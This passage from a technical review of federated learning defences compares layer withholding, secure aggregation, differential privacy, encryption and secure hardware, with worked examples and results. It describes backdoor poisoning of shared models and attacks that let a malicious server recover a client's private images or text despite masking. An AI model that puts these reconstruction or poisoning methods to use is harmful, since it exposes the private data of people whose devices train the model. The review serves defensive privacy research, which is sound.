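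| CIFAR-100, added mark | 48% | 49% | 34% | 1% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10, green cars labelled as birds | 78% | 46% | 76% | 0.4% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10, unusual planes labelled as trucks | 79% | 84% | 69% | 47% | 75% |

FL-PLAS stopped the attacks that used added marks and green cars, and lost at most three points of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss on MNIST to the small network, which has four layers, two of which the clients kept. FLTrust was the only other defence that worked in most of these tests, and it requires the server to collect some clean data of its own. Its clean accuracy against the added mark was slightly better than that of FL-PLAS on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it failed on the unusual planes, where the attack succeeded 85% of the time.

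The clean accuracy figures need some caution. The paper's definition suggests that every client was tested on the same set of images, covering all classes. In Hussaini and colleagues' experiments, local training on uneven data sharply lowered accuracy on such a test, so a loss of only three points on CIFAR-10 would be surprising. It would be less surprising if each client was instead tested on images that matched its own data.

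Sharing more of the network may also weaken the defence. In another CIFAR-10 test with 90% hostile clients, the trigger succeeded 11% of the time when clients shared 10 or 11 layers and 37% of the time when they shared 12, while clean accuracy rose only from 77.0% to 78.5%. But a fourth setting, labelled "classifier", had a success rate of zero, which doesn't fit the trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of shared layers has to suit the network.

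The attack using unusual planes succeeded nearly half the time, even though each victim's head had trained only on clean data. A poisoned feature extractor can give these planes the features of a truck, which the victim's head has correctly learned to label as a truck. PFedBA probably exploits the same weakness deliberately, and with only 10% of clients hostile it succeeded almost every time against FedRep, which also withholds the head. Zhang and colleagues didn't test FL-PLAS against PFedBA.

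## Encryption, secure aggregation and differential privacy compared

When clients withhold layers from the server, each client trains those layers alone and ends up with a different model. Other defences keep every layer in the shared model. Secure aggregation and encryption stop the server from reading individual updates, differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from them, and secure hardware protects them on the client's device.

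### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation lets the server add up the clients' updates without seeing any single one. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret. One of them adds a random mask derived from it, and the other subtracts the same mask. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, write the message of client $i$ as

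$$y_i = v_i + \sum_{j>i} G(s_{i,j}) - \sum_{j<i} G(s_{j,i})$$

Here $v_i$ is the client's update, $s_{i,j}$ is the secret that clients $i$ and $j$ share, and $G$ stretches that short secret into a mask as long as the update. Suppose clients A, B and C have the updates 2, 5 and −1. A and B share the mask 40, A and C share 7, and B and C share 12.

| Client | Update | Masks | Message to the server |
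|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +40, +7 | 49 |
| B | 5 | −40, +12 | −23 |
| C | −1 | −7, −12 | −20 |
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 6 |

If C loses its connection before sending its message, its masks of 7 and 12 stay in the sum, and the server gets 26 instead of 7. Practical protocols therefore have clients split their secrets into pieces and share the pieces with other clients. Enough of those clients can rebuild a missing mask together. In Flamingo, a recent protocol, a small group of clients called decryptors does this.

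Secure aggregation computes the exact average, so the model loses no accuracy. In *FedML-HE*, a paper on encrypted federated learning, Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023) rate its overhead as medium and note that clients must stay synchronised and that dropouts cause problems.

Secure aggregation guarantees that the server learns only the sum of the clients' updates, but it doesn't limit what that sum reveals. To an honest-but-curious server, the sum of ten clients' gradients looks like the gradient of one large batch. That weakens most reconstruction attacks, but the subspace test in *DAGER* can handle large batches. If ten clients each train GPT-2 on 40 tokens and send one gradient, the total of 400 tokens is below the 768 numbers in each vector, so the test should still work. The server wouldn't know who wrote each sentence unless the text revealed it.

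### Servers that send different models to different clients

A malicious server can defeat secure aggregation without breaking the masks. In an attack by Pasquini and colleagues, the server sends the real model to one target client and sends every other client an altered model that produces zero gradients. The sum then equals the target's gradient, however many clients take part.

In the digit classifier, the server could give all 200 units in the second layer very large negative biases. The units would output zero, so no error would pass back to the first two layers, and the head's weights would have zero gradient because their inputs were zero. Only the head's ten bias gradients would remain. Clients that withhold the head don't send those either, which makes this attack slightly easier.

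The other clients can notice that their gradients are zero and refuse to continue, which leaves the server with masks it can't remove. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a second attack, the canary gradient, that is harder to spot. It uses as few as two parameters, such as the scale and shift of one channel in a normalisation layer. The server trains the target's model so that these parameters get a nonzero gradient only if a chosen image is in the batch. In the other clients' models it sets both parameters to zero, so their gradients are also zero. All the other parameters behave normally.

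On a 20-layer ResNet, this attack detected the chosen image with about 99% accuracy for batches of up to 128 images, and with more than 96% in the worst configuration. It never missed the image, and the false alarms came from similar-looking pictures. A FedBN client doesn't share its normalisation layers, so the server couldn't plant the canary there, but it could choose other parameters.

One remedy is for each client to derive its masks from both the shared secret and the model parameters it received. If two clients received different models, their masks don't cancel and the server gets noise. This adds no rounds of communication, though clients need a trustworthy way to learn one another's public keys.

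Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* that the remedy can't detect a server that sends the same altered model to every client, and that it rules out systems in which clients are supposed to receive different models. They give personalised federated learning as an example, but the remedy would be compatible with FedPer, because the server sends every client the same shared layers.

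### Clients that share different parts of the model

Secure aggregation hides a client's number only by adding other clients' numbers to it. Suppose nine phones train the same 100 of the 200 units in the digit classifier's first layer, and one laptop trains all 200. The sums for the other 100 units contain only the laptop's gradients. If the laptop trained on one image, the server can recover the image by division, and it can link the image to the laptop because it assigned the units.

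Systems of this kind exist because phones differ in memory and speed. *Breaking Privacy in Model-Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) presents two attacks on them that work despite secure aggregation. The Convergence Rate Attack targets schemes in which clients train "the same subset of the global model", and the Rolling Model Attack exploits schemes that change which parameters clients train from round to round. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attacks reconstructed batches of up to 20 images almost perfectly.

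The study concerns clients with different capacities, so it doesn't establish what happens when all clients withhold the same layers. The weakness should not arise then, because if ten clients all withhold the head, all ten still contribute to every number in the sum. The risk returns if each client chooses which layers to withhold, as in Na and colleagues' Fragmented Federated Learning, because only one client might send a particular layer.

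Sharing the same layers doesn't remove every gap, since a client's update can contain zeros. If only one client's text uses a rare word, that word's row in the summed embedding gradient belongs to that client alone. Suimon and colleagues close this gap by revealing a sum only where at least $t$ clients sent a nonzero value:

1. Each client adds an extra mask, shared with the decryptors, to its nonzero values only.
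2. It also tells the server which positions are nonzero.
3. The server passes the positions to the decryptors, who count the contributors to each one.
4. The decryptors send back the extra masks only for positions with at least $t$ contributors.

A server that reports false counts gains nothing, because the masks it gets back won't match those in the sum. However, it still learns which positions are nonzero. Suimon and colleagues consider this a minor threat, but in the digit classifier a first-layer weight has zero gradient if its input pixel is black. For a client with one image, the list of nonzero positions would reveal the outline of the handwritten digit.

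### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change what an attacker sees. A method $f$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record and any set of outputs $s$,

$$\Pr[f(D) \in s] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[f(D') \in s] + \delta$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ limits how much more likely an output can become when a record is added, and $\delta$ is a small probability that the limit fails. If $\delta$ is negligible and a record is initially as likely to be in the data as not, an attacker guessing whether it was there can be right at most 55% of the time when $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, 73% when it is 1 and 99.97% when it is 8.

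To get this guarantee, a client first clips its update to a maximum length. If the maximum is 1, an update of $(3, 4)$, whose length is 5, shrinks to $(0.6, 0.8)$. The client then adds random noise to every number in the update. For $\varepsilon$ below 1, the standard deviation of the noise has to be at least $\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the largest possible distance between the updates from two neighbouring datasets.

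The noise can easily be much larger than the update. Clipping the digit classifier's update to a length of 1 makes $\Delta$ equal to 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of about 19, while a typical entry of the clipped update is about 0.002. Averaging the updates of 100 clients reduces that standard deviation only tenfold.

With 100 clients, the average needs only a tenth as much noise if the server adds it after averaging. But this central approach protects people only from other clients and from users of the finished model, because the server sees the raw updates. Pasquini and colleagues note that a malicious server can skip the noise.

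In an intermediate solution, each client adds some noise and secure aggregation hides the individual updates. *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026) splits each noisy update among several servers instead of masking it. For example, a client could split the value 7 into 12, −9 and 4 and send one number to each server. Each server adds up the numbers it receives, and a final server combines the totals. A single server learns nothing about any client, but all the servers together could rebuild every noisy update.

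If a malicious server isolates one client by making the other clients' updates zero, honest clients still add noise to those updates, so the sum stays noisy. But the server then knows whose data the sum describes.

Comparisons between studies depend heavily on the size of the privacy budget. In Wei and colleagues' overview of more than 70 articles on differentially private federated learning, budgets range from 0.01 to 1,000, and a budget of 1,000 guarantees practically nothing. Some experiments have no stated budget, such as Jourdan and colleagues' comparison of added noise with FedPer. The unit of protection also varies. A guarantee for single records gives little protection to a person who contributes 600 images, whereas a guarantee for whole clients covers all 600.

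### Different amounts of noise for different layers

Li, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *LaDP-FL*, try to lose less accuracy by adding noise layer by layer. After local training, each client proceeds as follows:

1. It skips every layer whose weights have a length below a threshold, and sends it without noise.
2. For each remaining layer, it turns the local and global weights into two probability distributions and measures how far apart they are.
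3. It adds more noise to a layer that is close to the global one and less to a layer that differs. The reasoning is that another client, who sees only the global model, learns more about a layer that resembles it.

On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer ResNet and 100 clients, accuracy at a privacy budget of 0.2 was 77.8%, compared with 58.4% with equal noise everywhere. At a budget of 0.5, it was 90.1%, compared with 70.6%. A small network on CIFAR-100 reached only 15.7% at a budget of 0.2, but with equal noise it reached 1.2%, barely above the 1% expected from random guessing.

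Noise cost much more accuracy when clients' data differed strongly. These are the CIFAR-10 results for the ResNet in two such tests:

| Clients' data | No noise | Equal noise, ε = 0.2 | Layered noise, ε = 0.2 | Equal noise, ε = 0.5 | Layered noise, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classes each | 61.3% | 30.3% | 42.1% | 35.5% | 48.7% |
| Very uneven mix of classes | 45.2% | 15.1% | 26.9% | 17.3% | 31.8% |

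Under these conditions, FedPer beats FedAvg by a wide margin on each client's own data. Adding noise and withholding layers therefore work best in opposite situations, though the accuracy figures aren't directly comparable.

The privacy guarantee is also weaker than a budget of 0.2 suggests. It applies to a single round, and training lasted 400 rounds with a tenth of the clients in each, so an average client took part 40 times. Simply adding up the budgets over those 40 rounds gives $\varepsilon = 8$, and the failure probability of 0.02 per round adds up to 0.8, which leaves almost no guarantee by the end. Layers below the threshold get no noise, and no finite budget can cover numbers that a client sends exactly.

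Li and colleagues assume that the server is fully trustworthy, and they tested only an attack by another client. The attack used a generator, much like Hitaj and colleagues' attack. They scored the generated images by their distance from real ones, so a higher score means less realistic images. On CIFAR-10, the score was 53 without noise, 111 with equal noise and 121 with layered noise. These scores don't measure protection against a curious server, which would directly receive the layers that have no added noise.

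### Noise on the shared layers only

Withholding layers and adding noise can work together. If a FedPer client clips its whole update to the shared layers and adds noise in every round, the differential privacy guarantee covers anything the server or another client can infer from the updates. This includes facts about the withheld head, because clipping limits the update's size regardless of the head the client used.

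The differential privacy guarantee doesn't cover the head, which was trained on the client's data without noise. Once outsiders can query the finished model, the noise on the shared layers doesn't limit what they can learn from the head's outputs.

A guarantee for single records is harder to combine with a private head. The usual method clips each record's gradient before adding noise, and its accounting assumes that removing a record changes only that record's gradient. But if the head has trained on the record, removing it also changes the head, which alters the gradients of all the other records. The client would have to add noise when training the head too, or rely on the guarantee for its whole update.

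A privacy budget also doesn't predict how well a particular attack will do. Li, Xu and Dras recovered most words at noise levels that made the model useless, while much less noise defeated the exact-recovery attack in *DAGER*.

### Encrypting the updates

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add numbers it can't read. Its encryption function $\mathrm{Enc}$ satisfies $\mathrm{Enc}(a) + \mathrm{Enc}(b) = \mathrm{Enc}(a + b)$. The clients encrypt their updates, the server adds the ciphertexts and sends back the total, and the clients decrypt it. Unlike secure aggregation, this also hides the averaged model from the server.

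Encryption barely changes accuracy, but it commonly increases computation and communication about 15-fold. The protection depends on who has the key. In Jin and colleagues' default setup, all clients share one key, so a single client that cooperates with the server can expose everyone's updates. A threshold scheme, which requires several clients to cooperate to decrypt, makes this harder.

Encryption doesn't protect clients from one another, because each client decrypts the shared model in every round and can attack it just as it could in FedAvg.

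### Encrypting only the most sensitive parameters

FedML-HE, Jin and colleagues' system, lowers the cost by encrypting only some of the parameters. Clients first build a sensitivity map. For each parameter $w_m$, a client calculates how strongly its gradient responds to the correct answers $y_k$ of $K$ examples:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\frac{\partial}{\partial y_k}\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_m}\right)\right|$$

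The clients encrypt their maps, the server combines them, and all clients then encrypt the same top fraction $p$ of parameters. The formula measures the response to the label, not to the pixels, so it only indirectly indicates which parameters reveal an image.

Jin and colleagues tested the maps on LeNet with CIFAR-100 images. They ran Zhu and colleagues' search ten times per setting and kept the best reconstruction. Encrypting the top 10% of parameters stopped the attack, while randomly chosen parameters gave protection only once 42.5% were encrypted. On BERT, encrypting the top 30% protected text better than encrypting a random 75%. Jin and colleagues recommend encrypting the top 30% along with the first and last layers. When only 10% of parameters were encrypted, the overhead was close to that of unencrypted training.

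This shows that the map finds the parameters that matter to one fairly weak search, but not that the other 90% are harmless. In the digit classifier, 10% of the parameters is 19,921 numbers. If all 200 first-layer units are active for an image, hiding one pixel from the division method requires encrypting that pixel's weight in every unit, so encrypting 10% of the parameters could hide at most 99 of the 784 pixels.

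Jin and colleagues also offer a proof, but it assumes that noise is added to every unencrypted parameter and that the parameters' sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proof adds up a separate privacy budget for each parameter. If noise alone gives a total budget of $J$, encrypting the most sensitive fraction $p$ lowers it to $(1-p)^2 J$, so encrypting the top 10% reduces it by only 19%, to $0.81J$. For the digit classifier with noise of scale 1, $J$ is about 100,000, so $0.81J$ is still too large to give a useful guarantee.

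Huang, Samaraweera and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning*, derived a lower limit on the attacker's expected squared error:

$$E \ge \frac{m}{\dfrac{D(1-z)}{\sigma^2}\,S + \lambda}$$

The image has $m$ values and the model has $D$ parameters. Clients encrypt a fraction $z$ of the parameters and add noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the rest. $S$ measures how strongly the most revealing unencrypted entry responds to the image, and $\lambda$ reflects what the attacker already knows about such images. Encrypting the most sensitive entries helps by raising $z$ and lowering $S$.

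Without noise, the limit is zero, as it is in Sha and colleagues' formula for partial messages. Noise of $10^{-6}$ did not affect training, but noise of $10^{-3}$ raised an 18-layer ResNet's final loss from 1.64 to 2.55. Reducing the noise from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ multiplies the first term of the denominator by a million, while encrypting 90% of the parameters divides it by only ten. For the ResNet and MobileNetV3, a smaller image classifier, the limit stayed low until clients encrypted more than 90% of the parameters.

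### Letting each client choose what to encrypt

A shared encryption map works less well when clients' data or devices differ. *SenseCrypt* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) groups clients with similar data and lets each encrypt as much as its processor and connection can handle without delaying the others. Its reported training time is 58.4% to 88.7% lower than with traditional encryption methods.

To form the groups, each client sends the server a score for every parameter in the first round, roughly the absolute value of the parameter times its gradient. The server knows the parameters it sent out, so if the clients calculate the scores at those values, it can divide each score by the size of its parameter to recover the size of every gradient entry, but not its sign. The digit classifier's input pixels are never negative, so the sizes alone would reveal the image of a client that trained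 on just one. The system makes adding noise to the scores optional, but this calculation suggests that it should be compulsory.

*SelectiveShield* (Li, Yan and Liu, 2025) combines encryption, withholding and noise. Each client marks its most sensitive parameters. Every client encrypts the parameters that enough clients mark. Parameters that only a few clients mark stay on those clients, and the rest have noise added. A trusted second server holds the key, so no client can decrypt another's update.

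The table shows accuracy at a budget of 1, for 20 clients with moderately different data after ten rounds.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, guarantee for whole clients | 53.8% | 24.5% |
| Noise, guarantee for single records | 49.2% | 30.8% |
| FedML-HE | 57.1% | 27.0% |
| *SelectiveShield*, three thresholds | 54.2% to 58.7% | 39.7% to 41.6% |

The privacy budget covers only the part that clients upload with noise. Withholding also plays a small role. In a separate test without noise, clients using a threshold of 0.2, one of the three in the table, encrypted 0.45% of the parameters and withheld 0.27%. An attack on the labels identified which classes were present with 90% accuracy, down from 100% with nothing hidden. At a lower threshold, clients encrypted 4.9% and withheld 1.0%, and the attack's accuracy fell to 40%. Leaving noise off less than 1% of the parameters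 seems unlikely to explain a gain of about ten points on CIFAR-100, so other differences between the methods may have contributed.

### Secure hardware on the client's device

An attacker may be on the client's device instead of the server, for example as malware that reads a phone's memory during training. Masks and encryption don't stop this attacker, who sees the update before the client protects it. GradSec, a system by Ait Messaoud and colleagues, hides chosen layers in TrustZone, the protected part of many phone processors.

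TrustZone applications can use only 3 to 5 megabytes of protected memory. The digit classifier's first layer would take up about 0.6 megabytes, but an 18-layer ResNet needs about 45, so only some of the ResNet's layers can be protected on a phone. On LeNet-5, hiding the second layer stopped reconstruction and hiding the fifth hindered membership inference. An earlier system, DarkneTZ, could hide only neighbouring layers, so it had to hide four of the five to counter both attacks. GradSec hides only the second and fifth, which takes 8% less training time and 30% less protected memory. To defend against property inference, GradSec changes which two layers it hides, and this takes 57% less time than hiding four.

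GradSec assumes that something else, such as secure aggregation or protected hardware at the server, hides the updates after they leave the phone. Its threat model also excludes clients that tamper with training.

### Effects on attacks by other clients

A defence that hides updates from the server also hides poisoned ones. Some backdoor defences keep only the most typical updates, but the server can't pick these out if it sees only a sum or ciphertexts. Clipping limits how far one client can move the model, but Qin and colleagues found that it also lowers accuracy on clean data.

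Secure aggregation, encryption and differential privacy also leave every client with the same model, so adversarial examples still transfer from one client to another.

| Defence | Who is kept out | Formal guarantee | Effect on accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding layers | Server and other clients, from the withheld layers only | None | Often a gain on a client's own data when clients differ, a loss when they are similar, and usually a loss on everyone's data | Each client trains and stores these layers alone |
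| Secure aggregation | Honest-but-curious server, from individual updates | Yes, that the server learns only the sum | None | Extra messages and trouble with dropouts |
| Noise added by clients | Server and other clients | Yes, up to the total budget, for what clients send | Often a large loss, especially when clients differ | Little computation |
| Noise added by the server | Other clients and users of the finished model | Yes, if the server is trustworthy | Smaller loss | Little computation |
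| Encrypting every layer | Server, from the updates and the average | Yes, unless key holders help the server | Practically none | About 15 times the computation and traffic |
| Encrypting selected parameters | Server, from those parameters | Only with noise on the rest, and weak at usable noise levels | Practically none without noise | Roughly in proportion to the share encrypted |
| Secure hardware | Attackers on the client's device, from the hidden layers | None; it relies on the hardware | None | Slower training and little protected memory |
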